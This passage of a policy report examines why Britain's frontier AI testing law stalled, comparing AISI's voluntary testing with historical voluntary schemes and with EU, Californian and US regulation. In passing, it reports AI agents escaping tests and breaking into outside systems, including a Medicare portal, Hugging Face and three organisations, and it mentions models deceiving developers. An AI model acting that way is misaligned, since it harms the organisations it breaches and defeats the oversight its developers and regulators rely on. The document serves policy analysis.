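Economic policy is a better explanation for 2025. Ball recalls that Starmer had made growth his main aim and expected AI to contribute to it. Jirotka and Grieman (2025), two Oxford researchers, attributed the hesitation to a "fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, also connected British AI policy with the government's mission to revive a weak economy. These are outsiders' interpretations, but the *Guardian* reported in June 2025 that ministers feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. AISI made this policy easier to defend, because ministers could court the companies while pointing to a public body that tested their products.

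Growth cannot be the whole explanation, because Burnham took office with different priorities and still did not revive the law. His government might also fear losing investment, but in December Reynolds chose to talk about access to models.

Relations with Washington may explain the timing of the first postponement. Kyle made his promise in November 2024, the month Trump won the election, and the Bill was delayed the following February, soon after Trump took office. That same month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. The history *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes Britain as less cautious than the European Union but more willing than the United States to address risks. This middle position becomes harder to maintain when an American administration dislikes foreign regulation.

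But Trump was not in office when the King's Speech of July 2024 left out an AI Bill. Ministers have also been willing to confront a powerful American when the public was angry enough. In his October speech Narayan said he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world", evidently meaning Elon Musk, over the sexualised images people made with Grok. AISI probably made fear of Washington a stronger reason for delay, because ministers also risked losing its early access to models.

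A shortage of parliamentary time is the weakest explanation. The first session under Labour lasted from July 2024 until the spring of 2026, much longer than the usual year. Kyle chose to replace his short original Bill with a larger one that would need more time. The government also found room for AI provisions in the Crime and Policing Act and in the cyber Bill, the latter within a week of saying it would explore the matter. AISI may, however, have made a frontier Bill seem less urgent than others competing for time.

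Changes of minister did some damage to the Bill's prospects. Kyle had publicly promised the Bill and had a personal stake in it, unlike his successor, Liz Kendall. The reorganisation of July 2026 then abolished the department. But Narayan, the person best placed to revive the testing law, was already minister for AI under Starmer, and Burnham kept him in post and gave him a seat in Cabinet. AISI should also have softened the effect of the turnover, since its staff could brief each new minister. They briefed Burnham with some success, but as civil servants they could not introduce a Bill.

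Concern about growth and Washington most likely stalled the Bill in 2025, and the change of government in 2026 most likely ended what remained of it. Much of the evidence for the first claim comes from anonymous sources, and the evidence for the second is mainly the order of events.

### Whether the amendment replaces the voluntary approach

Kyle's first plan would have turned developers' promises to share their models into legal duties. If the October amendment does only what the government has described, it will not convert voluntary commitments into law in this way. Those promises would stay voluntary, and the reporting rules would cover incidents, for which Britain had no voluntary scheme comparable with its testing agreements.

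If Smith is right about how broad the power is, ministers could one day use it to require some developers to test their models. This would only partly turn the state's expertise into binding rules, because it would cover only developers that essential services depend on and risks that affect those services. Ministers would also have to make the regulations first, and in December 2026 one minister was arguing against compulsory tests.

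The amendment may make a fuller law more or less likely. It would give regulators experience of AI incidents, and their reports could reveal dangers that developers had not disclosed. But it also lets ministers answer demands for legislation by saying they have already legislated.

AISI's research seems to have played only a small part in bringing about the amendment. When MPs examined the Bill in committee, they had a proposed amendment on AI failures and evidence citing AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the government did not propose its own amendment until October. In the meantime, agents escaped from tests and broke into real systems. *Information Age* reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June and that the Australian government learned of it only in September. These incidents gave ministers a clear reason to want faster reports, and the October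 announcement discussed incidents involving agents at length.

Even the idea of losing control of AI had another official source. The head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had earlier warned of autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library. The Cabinet Office defined the risk in very similar words in October. AISI may have helped with the policy behind the amendment, and it is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving agents. AISI had such an incident itself in July, and officials may have learned as much about the need for reporting from that as from its published measurements.

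The government's next promised amendment has a similar history. The Commons committee had already been warned in written evidence that leaving the public sector out of the Bill created a gap in accountability. On 30 November, after hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, ministers agreed to review whether the rules should cover government services.

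## Earlier schemes that began without a statute

By December 2026 AISI had worked for 37 months without legal powers. British embryo researchers and the makers of internet-connected devices spent longer than that under voluntary rules before Parliament legislated. American government chemists studied food adulteration for more than 20 years before Congress passed a national law, and British newspapers have regulated themselves since 1953. These histories give some idea of what raises or lowers c, the chance that a finding of harm leads to a law, but they can't be used to estimate its value.

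### Embryo research and IVF, 1985 to 1991

Louise Brown, born in Oldham in July 1978, was the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. No British law covered IVF or research on human embryos. In 1982 ministers asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock for advice. It considered evidence from about 300 individuals and organisations in the field, and 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. Its report of July 1984 recommended a statutory authority to license clinics and laboratories, and a ban on research on any embryo more than 14 days after fertilisation.

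Most of the peers and MPs who debated the report that autumn opposed embryo research altogether. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) describes a memo of 6 November 1984 from the archives of the Medical Research Council, a public funding body. The memo discussed "voluntary interim licensing arrangements" and reported that Norman Fowler, the minister responsible, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and was expected to raise the idea of urgent self-regulation. The scheme therefore began partly as a way to relieve pressure on ministers, and critics suspect the same of AISI.

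The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985. AIM25's archive catalogue entry, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, describes it as an interim measure until the government legislated. Clinics and researchers applied to it for licences, and its members normally visited applicants before deciding. The authority cost £82,000 in 1985–86, according to Hansard (1986). It had no legal power over anyone who ignored it, but scientists who hoped for a grant from the council had good reason to comply.

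Researchers also faced a possible ban, which would have been much worse for them than regulation. In December 1984 Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a Bill to ban the creation or use of human embryos for any purpose except helping an infertile woman to become pregnant. MPs backed it by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985. Peter Braude, a scientist who lobbied against the Bill, recalled in a talk reported in Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here* that it failed that summer only because its opponents made long speeches until it ran out of time. Any MP could introduce a similar Bill the following year.

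The government still moved slowly. It consulted on a statutory authority in December 1986 and published a White Paper, a formal statement of its plans, in November 1987. The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* reported at the time that, judging by earlier votes, four in five MPs thought an embryo should have all the rights of a human being. Ministers avoided taking sides by promising MPs a free choice between licensed research and no research. By Braude's account, the voluntary body renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority in December 1988, which made its temporary status even clearer.

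Opinion in Parliament shifted as the research began to produce results. Powell opposed research on embryos but approved of testing them for inherited disease before doctors placed them in the womb. Campaigners answered that nobody could develop such tests without research, and Powell challenged them to prove it. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that his challenge pushed scientists to work seriously on the technique from 1986. Five days before the decisive Commons vote in April 1990, a team at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancies after such a test. MPs then voted for research by 364 to 193.

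In 1985, 78 per cent of the MPs who voted supported Powell, while 65 per cent supported research five years later. A general election came between the two votes and many more MPs took part in the second, so these figures may exaggerate how many MPs changed their minds. But the voluntary authority had kept research going, under rules that ministers could defend, long enough to produce a benefit that MPs could see.

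The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act received Royal Assent in November 1990. Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, said that many of its provisions reflected Warnock's thinking (Hansard, 1990). The voluntary scheme, and then the Act, adopted the 14-day limit from her report. Clarke also recommended that MPs read a survey of foreign laws that his department had commissioned from Jennifer Gunning, the interim authority's former secretary. The Act's main provisions were due to take effect on 1 August 1991 (Hansard, 1991), nearly six and a half years after the voluntary scheme began.

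Clarke said that scientists had behaved responsibly and followed the interim authority's guidelines, but he still argued for a law. He pointed out that without one, a researcher could legally try to clone a person. He also said that many of the scientists wanted legislation "so that everyone knows exactly what is allowed". Under the British government's 2024 conditions for legislating on AI, the scientists' good behaviour would have been a reason to wait.

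The licensing authority almost certainly made the Act more workable by trying out applications, visits and the 14-day limit first. *The embryo as moral work object* argues that the promise of a statutory authority was crucial to the Act's passage, since it made scientists answerable to the public. It is less clear that the voluntary scheme made a law more likely, because Warnock had recommended one before the scheme existed and researchers would have feared a ban anyway.

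### Harvey Wiley's laboratory, 1883 to 1906

The closest historical parallel to AISI is probably the chemistry laboratory of the US Department of Agriculture. Harvey Wiley became its chief chemist in 1883. Between 1887 and 1902 his staff published a ten-part study of adulterated food, but they could not make an American manufacturer change a recipe or withdraw a product. Unlike AISI, they did not depend on the goodwill of the companies whose products they tested, because they could buy samples in any shop.

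In 1902 Wiley began to test preservatives on people. Groups of about a dozen young men, soon known as the "Poison Squad", ate meals at the laboratory with measured doses of substances such as borax and formaldehyde. Chemists and doctors recorded the effects, and Wiley concluded that several common preservatives damaged health. By modern standards the evidence was weak, since the groups were tiny and there was no separate control group. But newspapers loved the story, and Wiley became famous.

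He used his fame to campaign, lecturing to women's clubs, supplying evidence to Congress and helping to draft Bills. AISI's civil servants could do none of these things without a minister's approval. His allies across the country included Alice Lakey, a New Jersey campaigner who gets credit for persuading more than a million women to write letters supporting a law. State food officials wanted national rules, and so did some manufacturers, including H. J. Heinz, who had learned to make ketchup without preservatives and faced cheaper rivals who used them. Opponents included makers of patent medicines and blended whiskey.

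Members of Congress had introduced more than 100 food and drug Bills in the previous 25 years. The one that succeeded passed the Senate by 63 votes to four on 21 February 1906. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, then caused a national uproar that helped the Bill pass the House of Representatives. President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act on 30 June. Because the Senate had voted before the uproar reached its height, much of the credit must belong to Wiley's long campaign and to his allies, though popular accounts often give most of it to Sinclair.

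The Act gave Wiley's bureau the job of examining samples, which turned an existing laboratory into a regulator's testing arm. It banned harmful added ingredients but did not list them or set limits, which left open the hardest scientific question of what counted as harmful. Food companies disputed Wiley's view of sodium benzoate, a preservative, and in 1908 Roosevelt appointed a board of outside scientists, which found small amounts harmless. Wiley lost other disputes too and resigned in 1912. An official who drafts a law on frontier models from AISI's results should expect similar arguments about how much of a dangerous ability is too much.

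The 1906 Act also did not require companies to test a medicine before selling it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved a new drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without checking whether the mixture was toxic. It killed 107 people. Congress responded in 1938 with an Act that required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Wiley's laboratory had shown a generation earlier that the state could test what people consumed, but Congress made testing before sale compulsory only after these deaths.

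Wiley's career is the best evidence here that an expert body without powers can make a law more likely. But he did this as much through campaigning as through chemistry, and it took him 23 years.

### Internet-connected devices, 2018 to 2024

In 2016 criminals used malicious software called Mirai to take control of about 300,000 internet-connected products, many of which still had their factory passwords. They used these products together to disrupt services including Netflix and the BBC. That year the British government said it wanted most new online products to be secure by default by 2021. In October 2018 it published a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines for manufacturers. According to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill*, ministers at first preferred to let the industry regulate itself.

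The *Policy background* chapter of the explanatory notes to the later Act cites estimates by the Internet of Things Security Foundation, an industry body. When the code came out, 9 per cent of manufacturers had an adequate way for outsiders to report security flaws. A year later, 13 per cent did. At four percentage points a year, half of all manufacturers would have had one by about 2028, seven years after the government's deadline.

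Ministers did not wait for that before opening a consultation on legislation in May 2019. This was only seven months after they published the code, so they must have begun to doubt it soon. Detailed proposals followed in July 2020. Most respondents to both consultations supported compulsory rules, which is unusual for an industry facing new costs. A careful manufacturer could expect to lose little, because its cheaper competitors would have to meet the same standard.

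During the same period, British officials worked with ETSI, a European standards body, to turn the code into an international technical standard, which ETSI adopted in June 2020. Australia and India published codes that followed the same 13 principles. A company selling cameras or smart speakers in several countries could therefore meet the British requirements without designing a separate product for Britain.

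The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* became law on 6 December 2022. It gave ministers the power to make detailed regulations, which they signed on 14 September 2023, according to techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*. The duties took effect on 29 April 2024 and cover three of the original 13 guidelines. Manufacturers may no longer use universal or easily guessed default passwords, must give people a way to report security flaws, and must publish how long a product will receive security updates.

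This is the clearest example of a voluntary text turning into law, though a modest one, since ten of the guidelines remain voluntary. The three duties cost companies little, and an inspector can check each of them without special access to the company. A duty to hand over an unreleased AI model for testing would be much more demanding. The nearest AI equivalent to the 9 and 13 per cent figures would be the share of frontier models that AISI had tested properly before launch, which the government does not publish.

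### The press, 1953 to the present

British newspapers founded their first self-regulatory council in 1953, four years after a Royal Commission had recommended one and shortly after an MP had introduced a Bill to impose one. Two more Royal Commissions criticised the council over the next 25 years. In 1990 a committee under David Calcutt, a lawyer, proposed a new Press Complaints Commission and gave the industry 18 months to show that self-regulation could work. Calcutt reviewed the results in January 1993, concluded that the commission had failed, and recommended a statutory tribunal. Ministers considered the recommendation until 1995, then rejected it.

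David Mellor was involved in both this story and that of the embryo Bill. In October 1989, as a health minister, he promised a law on embryo research "at the earliest opportunity" (Hansard, 1989), and the government introduced the Bill the following month. That December, by then at the Home Office, he warned the popular press that it was drinking in the "last chance saloon", though it has been given several more chances since.

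In 2011 the public learned that journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl, Milly Dowler. The scandal closed the newspaper and led to an inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson. In November 2012 he recommended that the press set up its own independent regulator, and that a statute provide for another body to check the regulator's independence. Opponents called this state regulation. Leveson rejected that description in a letter that Baroness Hollins, an independent peer, quoted to the House of Lords in May 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

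Politicians compromised on a Royal Charter, a formal grant from the Crown that needs no Act of Parliament. It created the Press Recognition Panel in 2014 to approve regulators that met Leveson's standards. The panel has approved only one, Impress, in 2016. Most large newspaper groups joined the industry's own Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which had no plans to seek approval, according to Hilary Benn MP's *Press standards* (2025). Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive* reported that IPSO covered more than 2,600 titles and Impress 193. Inforrm (2016) reported that MPs called IPSO "toothless" in September 2016 because it had never fined a newspaper.

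Parliament did pass one strong measure, section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. It would usually have made a publisher outside an approved regulator pay both sides' costs in a libel or privacy case, even if the publisher won. No minister ever brought the section into effect. Publishers strongly opposed it, the Conservatives promised in 2017 to repeal it, and Parliament did so in May 2024. PPA's *Specialist publishers welcome Government move to more robust press independence* gives the magazine industry's case that the section would have forced publishers to choose between a state-backed regulator and ruinous legal bills. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reported that Labour had no plans to bring it back.

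For 11 years, a statute that could have changed the behaviour of the press failed to do so. The AI clause in the cyber Bill carries the same risk, since ministers may never make regulations under it.

Royal Commissions, Calcutt and Leveson had examined the press in great detail, and Leveson's standards were specific enough to go into the Charter, so ignorance cannot explain the failure. A more likely explanation is that the industry was nearly united, could make a minister's life miserable, and had a serious objection in principle, that a government regulating newspapers might use its power to silence critics. AI developers can make a weaker version of this free speech argument, but their influence over ministers rests mostly on investment and access to models.

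The argument over press regulation continues. In August 2026, PoliticsHome's opinion article *Democracy depends on a trusted press but self-regulation isn't working* (2026) called IPSO unfit for purpose in its current form. In October, the Press Recognition Panel again asked the public for evidence on whether press regulation was effective (*PRP launches Call for Information*, 2026).

### Pesticides, takeovers and public health

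Three more British schemes extend the comparison.

| Scheme | How it worked | What happened to it | Use of the earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides Safety Precautions Scheme, 1957 to 1985 | Manufacturers agreed not to sell a new pesticide until government scientists had cleared it | The Food and Environment Protection Act 1985 replaced it after 28 years, largely because the European Commission objected that the voluntary scheme restricted trade | Strong: the new regulations kept official approval before sale |
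| Takeover Panel, 1968 to 2006 | City institutions wrote and enforced a code for company takeovers | The Companies Act 2006 gave it legal powers after 38 years, because a European directive of 2004 required a legal framework | Very strong: the same panel still writes the code |
| Public Health Responsibility Deal, from 2011 | Food and drink companies made pledges on matters such as salt, alcohol and calorie labels | It faded away after the 2015 election, and no Act replaced it as a whole | Slight: calorie labels became compulsory in large English restaurants in 2022 |

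The pesticides scheme and the Takeover Panel both had the respect of the industries they covered, and either might have stayed voluntary for much longer if European law had not obliged Britain to put it into law. Since Brexit, no outside body can impose that obligation.

The Responsibility Deal is the table's best example of substitution. Ministers launched it as a quicker alternative to regulation, and university researchers who evaluated it found that companies were already doing or planning much of what they pledged. The government announced a tax on sugary drinks in 2016, which came into force in 2018. So the deal did not permanently prevent binding measures, but what officials learned from the pledges contributed little to the tax.

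### What the schemes that became law had in common

Five of the seven arrangements became law, after about 4, 6, 23, 28 and 38 years. In the two fastest cases, connected devices and embryo research, the government published its plans early.

| Stage | Embryo research: months after March 1985 | Connected devices: months after October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on a law | 21 | 7 |
| Detailed proposals | 32 | 21 |
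| Bill in Parliament | 56 | 37 |
| Act | 68 | 50 |
| Main duties in force | 77 | 66 |

AISI's 37 months without a statute are therefore not a sign of failure in themselves. But by the same age, the device code had led to a Bill and the embryo scheme to a White Paper. Ministers had published no firm proposals for a law on frontier developers, apart from the clause on incidents in the cyber Bill. Published proposals give supporters something to defend and make it embarrassing for a minister to drop a planned law, the way the testing law was dropped in the summer of 2026.

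Its declared interim status seems to have helped the embryo scheme, because nobody could present the voluntary authority as the final answer. But interim status is not enough by itself. Calcutt gave the Press Complaints Commission an 18-month trial and found that it had failed, yet ministers left it in place for almost two decades more. The embryo authority's supporters wanted legislation to follow, while newspapers hoped the government would lose interest.

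Poor compliance with a voluntary code also doesn't reliably predict legislation. Device makers ignored much of the code and a law followed, but one also followed for embryo researchers, who obeyed their guidelines. Newspapers repeatedly broke their code and no law followed. The device figures were useful because they were simple, came from outside government and showed how far the industry was from a target that ministers had already announced. Without such a target, or a comparison with firms outside the scheme like the one that exposed Responsible Care, a government can present even slow progress as evidence that a voluntary approach is working.

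Scandals and disasters create a brief opening for legislation. Congress had a food Bill ready when Sinclair's readers became angry. Leveson took more than a year to report, and by then publishers had organised against him. This is an argument for drafting an AI Bill before an accident that might help it pass. It also suggests that AISI is useful even under a government that does not want to legislate, since AISI's tests and guidance would let a later government act quickly.

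The schemes that led to a statute differ most clearly from those that did not in whether the people the law would bind supported it. Embryo researchers wanted a statute because they might otherwise have faced a ban. Heinz and the more careful device makers stood to gain if their competitors had to meet the same standard. Almost all of the press opposed statutory regulation, and food companies preferred pledges to taxes. The Takeover Panel is an exception, because the City was content with its voluntary code and accepted a statute only when European law required it.

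Frontier AI falls somewhere between embryo research and the press. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for binding rules, but from American legislators, and no British developer faces anything like Powell's Bill. A credible proposal to halt frontier AI might help a moderate law pass, as Powell's Bill helped the 1990 Act. That would be risky, though, since 238 MPs voted for Powell's ban and it might easily have passed.

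### How far the comparison goes

Five of the seven schemes became law. Even if the seven were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 29 to 96 per cent. The true rate for voluntary schemes is probably lower than five in seven, because historians write mostly about schemes that led to famous laws or disputes, and obscure codes of practice that an industry abandoned leave little trace.

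AI is also changing much faster than the technologies in these cases. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete would double more than ten times in 50 months, the time between the device code and the Act. Embryo research also advanced quickly, but its central rule did not depend on the latest technique. Clarke explained the 14-day limit to MPs by pointing to the primitive streak, which appears at about that time in every embryo and is the first sign of the structure from which an individual develops (his speech is in Hansard). Nobody has found a comparable fixed point in the development of AI models.

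Where the developers are based also matters. Embryo researchers worked in British hospitals, often with public money, so Parliament could regulate them easily, although Clarke noted the argument that a ban would drive some abroad. Newspapers and food companies had British readers and customers they could not take with them if they left. Connected devices are a closer comparison to AI, since many of their makers are foreign and the law binds them through what they sell in Britain. These makers had little reason to leave the British market over a rule about passwords, but a frontier AI developer might do so over a compulsory test that the White House opposed.

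## What happened where the law came first

The European Union (EU) and California have legislated on frontier models, so they are a closer comparison for Britain than embryo research or food adulteration. The US federal government has not done so, but in June 2026 it used an older law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. These governments differ from Britain in how early officials see new models, how many technical staff they have, what they can make developers do, and how easily they can correct a bad rule.

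### A law first, then a code

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its draft had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Act entered into force in August 2024. It requires developers of all general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change that figure unless governments or the Parliament object.

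The Act does not explain how a developer should test for loss of control, or how much risk is too much. British ministers wanted to answer such questions before legislating, whereas in the EU independent experts answered some of them afterwards, in a code of practice published in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began to apply. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. Meta refused to sign, but 27 companies had done so by mid-September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

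For the first year of these duties, the European Commission could not compel anyone to answer its questions. Its officials instead held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which the Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls its first tool of choice. In practice this resembled the British arrangement, since companies largely chose what to show. But it had a known end date, 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers began, whereas the British government's 2024 conditions for legislating included no date.

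### Staffing an office after the law

The Commission's AI Office, which opened in 2024, enforces the rules for general-purpose models and has well over 100 other responsibilities. The following winter Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said it had about 85 staff, about 30 of whom were working on the Act. He pointed out that Britain's institute already had more than 150 people, even though it had no law to enforce.

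The office then grew slowly, for reasons that had little to do with the Act. Transformer found that it offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 on rigid pay scales and took months to hire someone. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and officials felt pressure to balance 27 nationalities. AISI had more freedom over pay and could hire people of nearly any nationality. It also started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. The two bodies compete for the same people. One of the first members of the AI Office's safety unit came from AISI, and at least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

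Some senior posts stayed empty for a long time. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced its choice, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, 19 months later.

By June 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, gave these figures to an MEP (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower count for the unit that evaluates models. By either count, the EU had fewer than half as many technical specialists on frontier models as AISI, which listed more than 100.

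Enforcement has brought some extra posts. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the two units most involved had 71 people between them, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts during 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 by 2030.

The Act also gives the Commission access to experts outside its own staff. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists advises the AI Office and can trigger an evaluation by warning the office that a model is dangerous.

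### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August, the Commission has had powers that AISI lacks over developers of general-purpose models. It can require any of them to provide documents and information. If these are not enough, or the panel issues an alert, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and the developer must give them access. It can order a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

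A developer under scrutiny can also offer commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding, as Christoph explains. This converts one company's promises into enforceable obligations. Kyle's 2024 plan would have done the same for all of Britain's testing agreements at once.

These powers do not include testing every model before release. Developers have to notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and those that signed the code also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks. But an evaluation needs a reason and takes time to arrange. The detailed rules on how developers must provide access came into force only on 10 August, eight days after the power to demand it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

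### Months of talks over Mythos

Anthropic's hacking model, Mythos Preview, put the European approach under pressure before those powers existed. In May 2026, a month after AISI published its tests of the model, Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told MEPs that her staff had talked with Anthropic but had not obtained access. LaCasse writes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had also declined to meet MEPs and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman promised to secure access, "if needed", once the powers took effect. OpenAI chose that moment to offer the Commission its own cyber model, so competition between developers can also help regulators get access.

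Anthropic offered ENISA access in early June, two months before the Commission gained its powers. The main issue still to be settled was how the European side would keep the model secure, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. American export restrictions then cut off foreign users for part of June. On 10 September a Commission spokesman announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Selected partners had by then been using the model for three months. The Next Web noted that ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

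The Commission had held its powers for 39 days by then, and those powers may have sped up the talks. But Anthropic made its offer before the powers began, and it was negotiating with an agency that does not enforce the AI Act. At least part of the delay came from the need for a secure way to handle the model, which a legislature cannot provide by passing a law. AISI, which received Mythos 5 before release, presumably had such arrangements already.

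A power to demand a model is most useful when a developer refuses to share it. The Commission has not used its power in such a case, and the Act, like a British law, might not cover a model such as Mythos 5.1 that was offered only to American organisations. The Mythos talks are therefore better evidence that skilled staff and secure facilities are valuable than that legal powers are weak.

### The first investigations

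The Commission's first step, within four weeks of gaining its powers, was to request information from more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

The AI Office paid particular attention to OpenAI and Anthropic because of the break-in at Hugging Face and a similar accident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Among other things, officials wanted to know whether the companies test models in environments the models cannot escape.

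In Britain, Onwurah put her questions about the Hugging Face break-in to a minister, and if a developer sends AISI incomplete documents, AISI can only ask again. The European Commission could question the companies directly and penalise them for not answering, which is the clearest advantage so far of legislating first.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

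Any case over the break-ins will have to get around the AI Act's exemption for research. Because the break-ins happened during tests, some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could instead treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legislators presumably exempted research to spare laboratories paperwork, when few people expected a test to damage another company.

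### The duties that the EU postponed

Most of the AI Act's rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, rather than frontier models. Many of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, and EU legislators passed it before the August deadline.

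The Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. It left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged.

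Sunak's argument for waiting fits the high-risk rules fairly well, since legislators set a deadline before anyone knew in detail how to meet it. But the EU needed only about eight months to change course. In the worked example on waiting, legislating early did much less harm when legislators readily undid their mistakes. The Omnibus is only modest evidence that they sometimes do, because they postponed the rules instead of repealing them and many companies wanted the delay. A mistake that suited companies and harmed the public might take longer to correct.

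### California's transparency law

California legislated with very little technical expertise of its own. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and asked a group of academics for advice. They reported in June 2025, and he signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. California therefore also sought expertise before it legislated, but it consulted academics instead of building expertise within government.

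SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model, including a summary of the risks they found. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but must alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

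The state needs few specialists to administer the law, because companies choose their own tests and thresholds and officials check whether they did what they promised. California's agencies don't have to test frontier models and can't demand access to them. But a developer can satisfy much of the law by writing an undemanding framework and following it, and an office without testers may not recognise that the framework is undemanding.

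The definition of a critical incident also looks too narrow after the summer of 2026. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would count only under another part of the definition, for instance if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Within a year of the first law, Californians were working on additions to it. Two of the bills that OpenAI endorsed, on safety assessors and AI auditors, would let outsiders judge the quality of a framework. OpenAI also requested a duty to notify victims, which would cover break-ins that the definition of a critical incident may miss. SB 53 itself requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year from 2027 to the definitions of the models and developers covered, though only the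 legislature can adopt them.

### American control without a new law

The US federal government started much as Britain did. In November 2023 it announced a testing institute inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, with no statute behind it and no power over developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute the following August. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote on X that Britain's AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, according to The Next Web.

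In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but concludes that this was a licensing system in practice.

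A developer that cannot check every customer's nationality may have to close a model to everyone, which would explain why an export rule aimed at foreign users led to the model's withdrawal.

Expertise had some part in this, but the power came from Congress, which had given the executive broad authority over exports in 2018, for other purposes. The Commerce Department could have used that authority without testing a model. CAISI probably made the voluntary framework worth having, because a government without testers could do little with 30 days' access. The export controls made the framework harder to refuse, since developers now knew what might happen to a model that the government had not cleared. In the economic models, voluntary agreements depend on a credible threat of this kind, which Britain has never had.

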